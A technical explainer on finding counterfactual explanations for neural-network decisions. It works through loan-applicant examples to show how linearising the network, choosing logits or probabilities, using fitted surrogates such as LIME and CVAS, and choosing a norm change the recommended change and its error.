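# Linear approximation of neural networks for counterfactual explanations: method, error and faithfulness

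## Counterfactual explanations and why they are hard to find in a neural network

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's decision by naming a change to the input that would have reversed it. In the standard example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the source of this example, argues that people can use such a statement without understanding any of the model's internal workings, which may involve millions of interacting variables.

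The input x is a list of numbers called features, which here are income, debts and years in the current job. The network turns x into a single number f(x), called the score or logit, which is its output before conversion into a probability. The bank lends when f(x) ≥ 0, so these scores make up the desired class, and the inputs with a score of exactly 0 form the decision boundary. A counterfactual is a changed input x + δ that the model places in the desired class, ideally one close to x. A stated norm measures the size of the change δ.

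The choice of norm can change the counterfactual substantially. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would bring a given prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual was a grade average of 8.4, which no American law school applicant has had, and an exam score of 20.6. When they rescaled each feature by its spread in the data, the counterfactual for the same student and network was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. They recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect). This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes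 the explanation easier to state.

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates the question of which profile would have got the loan from the question of what the applicant could do to acquire that profile. Recourse is a counterfactual offered as advice, so it is limited to actionable changes, the ones the applicant can make. She can change her bank balance directly and her credit score only through other actions, but she cannot change her birthplace. Features also affect one another. For example, a better-paid job raises income and resets the years in the job to zero. Most methods treat features as separately adjustable because accounting for these effects requires a causal model that nobody has. Karimi and colleagues warn that the resulting advice may be needlessly demanding or impossible to follow.

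A method's validity is the share of inputs for which it returns a counterfactual that the real network puts in the desired class. Validity alone is not enough to judge a method, because one that always recommended tripling a person's income would probably score well. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, therefore measures validity separately from the number of features changed and the distance moved.

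### The search as an optimisation problem

Finding the best counterfactual is a constrained minimisation:

minimise cost(δ) subject to f(x + δ) ≥ 0, with δ actionable.

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, use this form and add a plausibility constraint, so that x + δ describes a person who could exist. Wachter and colleagues instead fold the requirement on the score into the objective as a penalty:

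min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x′ is the candidate counterfactual, y′ the score it should reach, d the distance from the original input, and λ the weight on the penalty for missing y′. In practice, one fixes λ, minimises over x′ by gradient descent, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

Raising λ brings the result of the penalised search closer to the boundary. Take a single feature, a score that rises by g for each unit of it, a target of 0 and the absolute change as the distance. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimiser leaves the score at −1/(2λg), which is slightly short of the boundary, on the refusing side, for every finite λ. With a target a little above 0, the search can cross the boundary if λ is large enough.

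The more serious problem is that gradient descent may settle in a local minimum, where no small step gives an improvement even though a better point exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues restart the search from several random points and keep the best result. This does not guarantee that the search finds the best counterfactual, or even that it finds any counterfactual for everyone who has one.

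### Why the network makes the search hard

A perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, computes its score as a weighted sum w·x + b. The inputs with a score of at least 0 fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the function being minimized is also convex, such as a norm, and the actionable changes form a convex set, every local minimum is a global one.

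Hidden layers remove this guarantee. Consider ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of their inputs. Two such units are enough to cause trouble. Let x be a single number and let

f(x) = max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x) − 1.

The score is at least 0 when x ≥ 1 and when x ≤ −1/3, so the desired class consists of two separate pieces. At x = 0.1, the score is −0.9 and rises to the right, so a search that starts there and follows the slope moves right and stops at x = 1, a distance of 0.9. The nearest counterfactual is at x = −1/3, a distance of about 0.43, but the score falls at first when moving towards it.

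A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) points out that searching for a counterfactual within one piece is a convex problem. But a large network has very many pieces, and the nearest counterfactual may lie in any of them.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) make the contrast exact in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They ask whether flipping at most k features, each 0 or 1, can change a model's decision. For a perceptron, answering this takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm can calculate how much flipping each feature would raise the score (the feature's weight if it is 0, or the negative of that weight if it is 1), flip up to k features with the largest positive gains, and check whether the decision changes. If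 it doesn't, no other choice of at most k features will change it, because the gains add up.

In a network with hidden layers the gain from one flip depends on the others, and Barceló and colleagues prove that the same question is NP-complete. A proposed answer is still easy to check, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would yield such a method for every problem in the large class NP, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their proof goes through vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of choosing at most k nodes in a graph so that every edge touches a chosen node. It is easy to see how a network can encode this. Give each node u a feature y_u, equal to 1 if the node is chosen, and let the score be

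f(y) = −Σ max(0, 1 − y_u − y_v), summed over all edges (u, v).

Each hidden unit corresponds to one edge and subtracts 1 from the score when neither of that edge's nodes is chosen. If the original input is all zeros, the score reaches 0 exactly when the chosen nodes cover every edge. The counterfactual that changes the fewest inputs is therefore a smallest vertex cover, so a network with just one hidden layer can encode the problem of finding one.

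The theorem concerns 0/1 features, a cost that counts flips, and the worst case over all networks, including ones that nobody would train, so the difficulty may not carry over to explaining a real loan decision. A broader result comes from research on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to change a model's output), which studies nearly the same minimisation. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest change in the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), where n is the number of neurons. Taken at face value, that factor is about 7 for a thousand neurons.

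Minimising the penalised objective is also hard. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within even an exponentially large factor of the best, for networks with 0/1 features and a single hidden layer. This bound applies to the sum of the penalty for missing the target and the cost, not to the cost alone. They also consider this kind of theory largely unexplored for continuous features, such as income, so for many gradient methods nobody can say how far the answers are from optimal.

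Approximate methods can still be useful, and Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a reasonable counterfactual rather than the best one. Exact solvers can handle networks of modest size. The theorems only rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to work for every network, so efficient methods that usually work are still possible.

### Replacing the network with a flat approximation

The most direct simplification is to swap the network for something as easy to handle as a perceptron. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of the score's slopes at x, one per feature: how fast the score rises when that feature alone rises. From it comes the first-order Taylor approximation,

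f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

where the dot stands for multiplying each slope by the change in its feature and adding up the results. Using the right-hand side in place of the network is called linearisation.

The constraint f(x + δ) ≥ 0 becomes ∇f(x)·δ ≥ −f(x), which is a single linear inequality in δ because f(x) and ∇f(x) are fixed once x is given. If the gradient is not zero, a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) replaces the curved or broken boundary, and the permitted changes fill a half-space. The search is convex again if the cost function and the set of actionable changes are convex.

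Suppose the applicant's score is −1.2 and rises by 0.08 for each extra £1,000 of income. Linearisation gives 1.2/0.08 = 15, so by this estimate she needs another £15,000, which would take her income to £45,000. But suppose the network's slope drops to 0.02 above £40,000. At £45,000 her true score is −1.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.3, and the bank refuses her again. She actually needs an income of £60,000.

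*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that Taylor's theorem guarantees the accuracy of a linear approximation only for very small changes, whereas a counterfactual has to reach the decision boundary, which may be far away. Wachter and colleagues give an extreme example in which the score is a wavy function of one variable and the target is −10. The tangent line at the starting point reaches −10 at an input of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. The counterfactual they report is at 2.15. They chose this function to argue against local models, so the example shows that the error can be enormous, but not how often this happens with trained networks.

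### What it means for the approximation to be faithful

A linear surrogate is any linear function used to approximate the network near an input, whether taken from the gradient or fitted to sampled points. The word "faithful" can refer to at least three different properties of a surrogate.

Faithfulness can mean that the surrogate matches the network's values near x. Linearisation does this well almost by definition. In the two-unit example above, the linearisation at 0.1 is x − 1, which agrees with the network for every x ≥ 0 but still leads to a counterfactual more than twice as far away as necessary. A surrogate also doesn't need to match the network's values to give a good counterfactual. Multiplying a surrogate by ten makes its values near x badly wrong but doesn't move its boundary, so the counterfactual stays the same.

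Faithfulness can also mean that the surrogate's boundary lies where the network's boundary does. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that LIME, a popular method that fits a weighted linear regression to sampled points, can miss both the position and the slope of the nearest stretch of boundary. When they sampled around the closest boundary point instead of using LIME's weighting, the surrogate's agreement with the model's classifications near the input rose from 0.67 to 0.85 on a credit dataset, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure is closer to what a counterfactual requires, but it is an average over a neighbourhood. A surrogate can agree with the network on nearly all the neighbours and still put the boundary slightly too close to x, so that its counterfactual doesn't reach the network's boundary and the decision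 doesn't change.

The remaining meaning of faithfulness is that the surrogate yields the right counterfactual, which is the one that matters to the person who receives the explanation. The applicant will act on one figure, so how well the surrogate fits elsewhere is of no use to her. She needs the real network to approve her at £45,000, and she would like to know that it would have rejected her at £38,000.

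White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, directly measure how accurately a surrogate predicts the change needed to flip a model's decision. For one feature at a time, they find the smallest change that flips the real model's decision, calculate the change that the surrogate implies, and take the absolute difference, which they call the counterfactual fidelity error. They warn that ordinary goodness-of-fit statistics can be highly misleading about this error.

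In one case, a neural network gave a patient a 0.72 probability of diabetes. The patient's glucose was 0.24 on a standardised scale. The surrogate estimated that lowering it to −0.72 would change the classification, but the value actually needed was −1.08, so the estimated change was about a quarter too small. The estimates for body mass index and age were also too small, though a patient could not act on the age counterfactual anyway. Changing any one of the three features to its estimated value would not have changed the network's classification. This surrogate included squared and product terms, which helped it follow the network's curvature and which a linear surrogate lacks.

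## Choosing what to linearise and where

Linear surrogates for the same network and applicant can differ greatly depending on which output they approximate, how the slopes are obtained and where they are taken. Software often makes these choices by default, so they are easy to overlook.

### Logit or probability

A network that makes a yes-or-no decision normally converts its logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the bank lends when p ≥ 0.5, which is equivalent to z ≥ 0, then p and z have the same decision boundary, but their linear approximations have different boundaries.

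An applicant whose logit is −4 has an approval probability of 0.018, which has to rise by 0.482 to reach 0.5. The slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), is only 0.0177 at this point, so linearising the probability gives a required rise in the logit of 0.482/0.0177, or about 27, when a rise of 4 is enough.

The error grows quickly with distance from the boundary. For a logit of −k, the correct rise is k, but the predicted rise is sinh(k), the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. The prediction is 18% too large at a logit of −1 and 81% too large at −2. At −10, the predicted rise is about 11,000 instead of 10.

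The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), so the two point in the same direction. Linearising the probability therefore changes the same features in the same proportions as linearising the logit, but by the wrong amount. If the logit is close to linear, the resulting counterfactual will work on the real network but change the features far more than necessary, and a test of validity alone will not reveal the problem. Linearising the logarithm of the probability, which many training losses use, gives too small a change. At a logit of −4, it predicts that raising the logit by 3.4 is enough, when the applicant needs a rise of 4, so the applicant falls just short of approval.

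Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, describe a method that linearises a score between 0 and 1 and passes the result to a solver for linear models. They warn that it works well only if the score is approximately linear. A sigmoid output is not approximately linear between a confident refusal and the threshold. Another of their methods looks for the permitted change that most improves the linearised training loss. Only the gradient's direction matters in that method, so linearising the logit or the probability gives the same answer.

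If the bank lends only above a probability of 0.8, the function to linearise is the logit minus ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, so that the desired class still begins at a score of 0.

With several classes, the quantity to linearise is the difference between two logits, because the decision depends on which logit is largest. If a change raises the logit for "approve" by 1 but the logit for "refer to a manager" by 1.5, the applicant is further from approval than before. For the decision to be "approve", its logit must be at least as large as every other, which gives one linear inequality for each of the other classes. The search stays convex under the same conditions as with a single inequality.

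### Gradient or fitted surrogate

Slopes can come from the network's gradient or from a regression on its outputs. LIME, the best-known method of the second kind, needs only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out these steps:

1. Draw many perturbed versions a₁, a₂, … of the input x.
2. Run the model on each to get f(a₁), f(a₂), …
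3. Give each sample the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ is the kernel width.
4. Fit the linear function g that minimises the weighted sum of the squared errors (f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ))².

They also cap the number of features with non-zero weights to keep the explanation short. For classifiers, their f is the probability of one class, or a 0 or 1, so the problem with linearising probabilities applies here too unless the user supplies logits. They explain each class separately, whereas a counterfactual needs a regression on the difference between two logits.

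The kernel width determines how large a neighbourhood counts as local. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, note that a very wide kernel amounts to fitting one simple model to the whole network, while a very narrow one can reduce the fitted model to a constant. They also show that changing the width can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

The weights may also localise the fit less than expected. Laugel and colleagues give LIME's default width as 0.75√d for d features. If there are 100 independent, standardised features and the applicant is average on all of them, samples drawn from the features' distribution lie about 10 units from her, and roughly two thirds of them get weights between 0.13 and 0.22. With weights this similar, the regression is close to an unweighted fit to the whole data range. A narrower kernel would favour nearby samples,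 but hardly any exist.

LIME's standard implementation for tables has the further drawback that its coefficients don't show in which direction to change a feature, or by how much. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the implementation divides each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data, then replaces the feature with a 1 if the sample falls in the applicant's own bin and a 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient for income thus compares staying in her quarter of the income distribution with leaving it in either direction. Anyone who wants counterfactuals from LIME should turn the binning off.

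Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analyse C-LIME, a variant of LIME without bins. C-LIME draws samples from a normal distribution centred on x, with standard deviation σ, and fits an ordinary unweighted regression. They compare it with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at the samples. With enough samples, the two methods produce the same slopes.

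The one-feature case shows why. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, σ². By Stein's lemma, if the input is normally distributed, that covariance equals σ² times the average gradient. The slope is therefore the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad computes.

As σ shrinks towards 0, the average approaches the gradient at x. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat eight explanation methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, as approximations of the same model over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. They prove that however well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least as large as that of the best single linear fit to the whole network. Calling a surrogate faithful therefore makes little sense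 without specifying the neighbourhood.

For the applicant on £30,000, the plain gradient puts the necessary rise in income at £15,000 instead of £30,000, because it misses the drop in the slope of her score from 0.08 to 0.02 above £40,000. Averaging the slope over a neighbourhood with σ = £10,000 places about 16% of the samples above the kink, which lowers the average slope to 0.070 and raises the estimate to £17,000. Widening the neighbourhood further helps only a little. Half the samples are always below her income, where the slope is 0.08, so the average never falls below 0.05 and the estimate never exceeds £24,000.

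Those figures use a line that starts from her true score. C-LIME's regression also fits an intercept, and here its line passes below her true score. The line reaches 0 after a rise of £17,700 if σ is £10,000, and after £38,700 if σ is £50,000 (ignoring that many sampled incomes would then be negative). Some value of σ between these gives exactly the right answer, but picking it requires knowing the answer already. The theorem by Agarwal and colleagues equates the slopes of the two methods, but a counterfactual also depends on the intercept.

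#### When each is preferable

The network's gradient is the natural starting point when it is available and the features are continuous. One backward pass gives the slope for every feature, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 samples to produce one explanation of a random forest. Averaging gradients also tends to need fewer samples than regression. Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds in which the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while C-LIME's bound has the number of features itself as an extra factor. Both bounds are pessimistic, since about 100 samples brought the two methods into agreement in their tests, which used small networks and at most 15 features. Regression is the fallback when the bank reveals only its model's outputs, or when the model's gradient is zero almost everywhere, as in a random forest.

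Kinks and noise are reasons to average the gradient over a neighbourhood. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the edges, so the slopes for an applicant close to an edge may be wrong after a tiny step. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the averaged slopes can change between applicants, and this limit is inversely proportional to σ. However, stable slopes can still be wrong. If the nearest stretch of the decision boundary lies in the applicant's own linear region, the plain gradient is exact and averaging only adds error by mixing in slopes from other regions.

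Categorical features pose a different problem, because a slope between renting and owning a home describes values between the two that have no meaning. Han and colleagues recommend gradients or normally distributed samples for continuous features, and methods that switch features on and off, such as LIME, for features that are 0 or 1. None of the eight methods they examine suits features with several discrete values. If there are only a few categories, one can linearise the continuous features separately for each combination of categories.

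Many explanation tools report something other than slopes. Han and colleagues show that, for a linear model, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and LIME in its on/off form return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. With income in thousands of pounds, Gradient × Input gives our applicant's income a score of 0.08 × 30 = 2.4. If we mistook this score for the slope, we would wrongly tell her that earning another £500 was enough.

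Even a correct gradient at x may provide little information about the model's decisions elsewhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that, for any finite set of other points and any choice of labels for them, some polynomial gives those labels and matches the model's value and gradient at x. The gradient limits what the model can do at other points only if one also makes assumptions about the model, such as that its gradient is bounded and changes smoothly.

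### At the input or near the boundary

An alternative is to take the slopes at the decision boundary. Laugel and colleagues argue that a surrogate meant to approximate the boundary should be fitted to samples around it. Samples around x may all belong to one class, in which case their labels contain no information about where the other class begins. Samples from the whole dataset contain both classes, but features that matter everywhere then obscure those that matter locally. On a two-dimensional dataset of interlocking half-moons, LIME produced lines with similar slopes for three widely separated points, even though the model's boundary ran in clearly different directions near them. Tuning the kernel width helped much less than moving the samples, raising agreement with the model on the credit data by only 0.03.

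One method first draws points in a growing sphere around x until one falls in the other class. It then samples uniformly from a ball around that point, labels the samples with the model and fits the surrogate to them.

With access to gradients, one can linearise at a boundary point x_b instead. Since f(x_b) = 0, the constraint on the change becomes

∇f(x_b)·(x + δ − x_b) ≥ 0.

In the income example, x_b is £60,000 and the slope there is 0.02, so the surrogate puts the boundary in exactly the right place. It gives our applicant a score of −0.6 when her real score is −1.2, but this error doesn't change the counterfactual.

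A boundary point is already a counterfactual, or very close to one, but a point found by random search usually changes x more than necessary. Suppose the boundary is flat and there are 100 features. Among 10,000 random directions, the best one typically meets the boundary at about 2.6 times the shortest distance, and it changes every feature. A surrogate built around the boundary point indicates which way to move along the boundary to reach a point that requires less change, and it can take account of which changes are actionable. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) instead generates many boundary points without a surrogate, for example by binary search between pairs of inputs from opposite classes, and returns the one closest to x. Such a search will need more points as the number of features grows.

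Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, object that it is unclear how large the ball should be, and that one boundary point may not be enough. The two-unit network discussed earlier has boundary points at −1/3 and 1. A surrogate built around 1 does not show that −1/3 is closer for someone at 0.1.

#### The coverage-validity-aware surrogate

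Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse*, search for the boundary in a more directed way. To build their surrogate, CVAS, they take the ten approved examples in the data that are closest to the applicant in the L1 norm, then run a line search from the applicant to each one to find where the decision changes. The nearest of these ten points becomes x_b. For the two-unit network, this would find −1/3 as long as one of the ten examples lay on that side. Searching towards real examples may have another advantage, since *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) found that decisions are easiest to change when an input is near both the boundary and a data-rich part of the target class.

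The next step is to sample evenly from a ball around x_b and label each sample with the network. This produces an approved cluster with mean μ₊ and a refused cluster with mean μ₋. The surrogate will approve x if w·x ≥ b, so w and b have to be chosen. Let s₊ and s₋ be the standard deviations of w·x within the two clusters. If the surrogate puts both means on their correct sides, then

coverage = (w·μ₊ − b)/s₊ and validity = (b − w·μ₋)/s₋.

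Coverage and validity are each the distance from a cluster's mean to the surrogate's boundary, measured in that cluster's own standard deviations. If the mean is on the wrong side of the boundary, that measure is 0. High coverage suggests that the surrogate accepts most inputs the network approves, and high validity suggests that it accepts few that the network rejects. Validity here describes the surrogate, and is different from the share of a method's counterfactuals that work on the real network.

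Sliding the surrogate's boundary towards the approved cluster raises validity and lowers coverage. CVAS maximises the smaller of the two. At the best position they must be equal, because otherwise a small slide would improve the smaller one. Call their common value κ. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it is, so one can choose the scale that makes w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1. Adding κs₊ = w·μ₊ − b to κs₋ = b − w·μ₋ then gives

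κ = 1/(s₊ + s₋).

Maximising κ therefore means finding the w that minimises s₊ + s₋, then setting b = w·μ₊ − κs₊. The minimisation is a second-order cone program, a kind of convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently.

Bui and colleagues show that the result is the same as an older classifier, the minimax probability machine, which minimises the worst misclassification rate over all distributions with the clusters' means and covariances. That worst rate is 1/(1 + κ²), so κ = 3 guarantees an error of at most 10% in each class. The guarantee applies to points drawn at random from the clusters, so it does not cover a counterfactual, which the search places on the surrogate's boundary.

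Suppose income is the only feature and the samples spread evenly from £55,000 to £65,000 around the true boundary at £60,000. The clusters have means of £57,500 and £62,500 and equal standard deviations, so CVAS puts its boundary at £60,000. Bui and colleagues can also move the boundary into the approved side, to leave a margin in case the bank retrains its model. They move it by assuming that the refused cluster is more spread out than it is in the samples. In the version they prefer, they multiply s₋ by e^(ρ/2), where ρ is a parameter. With ρ = 1 the boundary moves to about £60,600, so the applicant needs about £600 more income. However large ρ becomes, the boundary never passes the approved mean of £62,500, so the radius of the ball limits the margin.

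Bui and colleagues prove that raising ρ always increases validity and reduces coverage under their preferred method of modelling the extra spread. With two other methods, raising ρ can do the opposite, and in one of their examples validity falls from 5 towards 4.5.

CVAS, like the method of Laugel and colleagues, can work from the network's decisions alone, so it doesn't require choosing between the logit and the probability. In tests by Bui and colleagues, it agreed with the network near the input more often than LIME did. But it depends on one boundary point and one radius, so the objections of Poyiadzi and colleagues still apply.

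### Feature scaling

All of these methods rely on distances, which depend on units. If income is in pounds and time in the job is in years, samples with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature vary the applicant's income by about £1 and her time in the job by about a year. The samples then provide almost no information about the effect of income. Agarwal and colleagues standardised every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before sampling.

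Scaling affects gradients and fitted surrogates differently. For a gradient, changing the unit of income from £1,000 to £10,000 makes the income slope ten times as large and any given change in income one tenth as large, so their product stays the same. The linearised boundary at x is therefore the same in any units, but the point on it nearest to x depends on the units. Suppose our applicant's score also rises by 0.3 for each extra year in her job. With income in units of £1,000, the smallest change in Euclidean norm that brings the linearised score to 0 is about £1,000 more income and 3.7 more years. With income in units of £10,000, it is about £13,150 more income and half a year more.

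For a fitted surrogate, rescaling also changes which samples count as near, so the surrogate's boundary can move. CVAS is partly protected because standard deviations adjust to the units, but its choice of approved examples and the shape of its sampling ball still depend on them. The ball's radius is also sensitive to outliers. Bui and colleagues set it to 5% of the largest distance between any two data points. If one applicant earned £2 million more than anyone else, the radius in unscaled data would be at least £100,000, and the ball would cover nearly all the other applicants' incomes.

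The scale that defines "near" can differ from the scale that measures how hard a change is. Standardising the features is reasonable for sampling because each feature then varies about as much in the samples as in the data. But using the same scale to measure difficulty assumes that one standard deviation of income is as hard to gain as one standard deviation of time in the job. Ross and colleagues allow the features to be rescaled before one limit is applied to all the changes, and they regard the limits as specific to each domain. A bank could therefore standardise its data to fit the surrogate, then weight each change by how hard it is for the applicant.

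## Solving the linearised problem

Linearisation leaves a single inequality to satisfy. Let s be the target score, which is 0 or slightly above, and let m = s − f(x) be the gap the applicant has to close. Write w for the gradient ∇f(x). The task is then to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to w·δ ≥ m.

With a fitted surrogate, w holds the surrogate's coefficients, and its own value at x replaces f(x) in the gap.

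A small network will serve as the example:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.8·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2.

Let x₁ be income and x₂ the years in the current job, both standardised. The applicant is average on both, so her input is (0, 0) and her score is −2. The hidden unit max(0, x₁ − 1) is off at this input, so the gradient is (1, 0.5). The target is 0, so the gap is 2, and she needs the smallest change that satisfies δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ ≥ 2.

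### Closed forms for three norms

The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it equals that product only when δ points along w. A change that closes the gap must therefore have a length of at least m/‖w‖₂, and only one change of that length works:

δ = (s − f(x))∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

In the example, ‖w‖₂² is 1.25, so the change is (2/1.25)·(1, 0.5) = (1.6, 0.8). Its cost, which is its length, is 2/√1.25, or about 1.79. A lemma in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) divides by ‖w‖₂² instead of ‖w‖₂ when giving the cost. This looks like a slip, because dividing by ‖w‖₂² gives the number that multiplies w, not the length of the change.

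The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. One unit of total change raises the linearised score by at most the largest slope, so the smallest change that reaches the target puts everything into the feature with that slope. Here that feature is income, and the solution is (2, 0), a total change of 2.

The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any feature. If each feature can change by at most c, the score rises most when every feature changes by c in the direction that raises it. The gain is then c times the sum of the absolute slopes. The slopes here add up to 1.5, so a gain of 2 requires c = 2/1.5, and the solution is about (1.33, 1.33).

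All three results follow from one formula. The dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·u over all changes u with a norm of at most 1, which is the most that one unit of change can raise the score. The smallest sufficient change therefore has norm m/‖w‖\*. The L2 norm is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are dual to each other. If every slope is 0, the linearised problem has no solution.

| Norm minimised | Change | L1 cost | L2 cost | L∞ cost |
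|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 1.79 | 1.6 |
| L1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| L∞ | (1.33, 1.33) | 2.67 | 1.89 | 1.33 |

The linearisation predicts a score of exactly 0 for each of these changes, though the real network may disagree.

The L1 answer is the easiest to explain to an applicant, but it is also the least stable. Suppose a unit of income costs 1 and a unit of time in the job costs c₂. The L1 answer changes only the feature with the largest slope per unit of cost. If c₂ is slightly above 0.5, the advice is (2, 0), and if it is slightly below, the advice is (0, 4). A small error in the gradient can cause the same jump. The L2 answer changes gradually. When each change is multiplied by its unit cost before squaring, it changes feature i in proportion to wᵢ/cᵢ², which gives (1.6, 0.8) at c₂ = 1 and (1, 2) at c₂ = 0.5.

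### Penalising distance instead of imposing a constraint

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out what Wachter's penalised search does when the score is linear. Their objective is

(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖₂².

Here λ multiplies the distance. In Wachter's original objective it multiplies the penalty for missing the target, so a small λ here corresponds to a large one there.

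Any part of δ at right angles to w adds distance without affecting the linearised score, so the best change has the form δ = t·w for some number t. Substituting this gives (t‖w‖₂² − m)² + λt²‖w‖₂², and setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t = m/(λ + ‖w‖₂²). The minimiser is therefore

δ = m∇f(x) / (λ + ‖∇f(x)‖₂²).

This is the constrained L2 answer with λ added to the denominator. It closes only a fraction ‖w‖₂²/(λ + ‖w‖₂²) of the gap, which approaches 1 only as λ goes to 0. In the example, λ = 1 gives a change of (0.89, 0.44) and a predicted score of −0.89. With λ = 0.1 the predicted score is −0.15, and with λ = 0.01 it is −0.016. With squared distance the shortfall is proportional to the gap, whereas it didn't depend on the starting score when the distance was the absolute change in a single feature. For the same gradient and λ, the applicants furthest from approval therefore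 miss by the most.

Reaching the target score requires lowering λ in Pawelczyk and colleagues' objective. They describe raising it, which is correct for Wachter's objective but not for theirs.

The 2021 preprint of the same paper, by Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), contains a more serious error. It gives an "optimal" λ of ‖w‖₂²/(‖w‖₂² − 1), which supposedly makes the counterfactual hit the target exactly. In the example this λ is 5. The minimiser of the objective is then (0.32, 0.16), with a predicted score of −1.6, so the applicant has covered a fifth of the distance. The mistake arises where the proof inverts the matrix wwᵀ + λI. The inverse is

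(1/λ)·(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖₂²)),

and the preprint omits the factor 1/λ. As a result its change grows with λ, although a heavier charge for distance ought to shrink it. The preprint itself remarks that the "optimal" λ is negative when ‖w‖₂ is less than 1, which would mean rewarding distance. The published version restores the factor and replaces the optimal value with the limit as λ goes to 0.

There are two simple ways to reach the target without shrinking λ towards zero. One is to replace the target s with the higher value s + mλ/‖w‖₂². In the example with λ = 0.1, setting the target to 0.16 gives a predicted score of exactly 0.

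The other is to change the penalty. Pawelczyk and colleagues also analyse the Carlini–Wagner attack, a method for constructing adversarial examples. With the boundary at 0, it minimises c·max(0, −2f(x + δ)) + ‖δ‖₂², where c is the weight on the penalty. On a linear score the minimiser is c·w until it reaches the boundary, which happens at c = m/‖w‖₂², or 1.6 in the example. Raising c further has no effect, because the penalty is zero past the boundary and moving further only increases the distance term. The solution with the squared penalty never reaches its target because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero as the score approaches it, whereas the slope of the Carlini–Wagner penalty stays constant up to the boundary.

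Another attack, DeepFool, takes the constrained L2 step with s = 0 and repeats it until the decision changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that on a linear score Wachter's method and DeepFool give the same answer as λ goes to 0. They also compare the two methods on networks with three small hidden layers, trained on income, bail and credit data. For each input they rank the features by how much each method changes them, and the average correlation between the two rankings is 0.93 to 0.97. They ask whether counterfactual explanations should be so similar to attacks.

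### Limits on the change

Some restrictions can be handled without a solver. If a feature cannot change, one sets its slope to zero and applies the same formulas to the rest. With income fixed, the example's answer is (0, 4) in all three norms. One also sets the slope to zero if a feature can move in only one direction and moving that way would lower the score.

The applicant may also face other limits. She may be able to raise her income by at most 1, or may have to keep her total debt below some multiple of her income. Ross and colleagues assume that the permitted changes form a polytope, a region with flat sides, written as Aδ + b ≥ 0, where each row of A and the matching entry of b describe one limit. Finding the permitted change with the lowest L1 cost is then a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly even with thousands of features.

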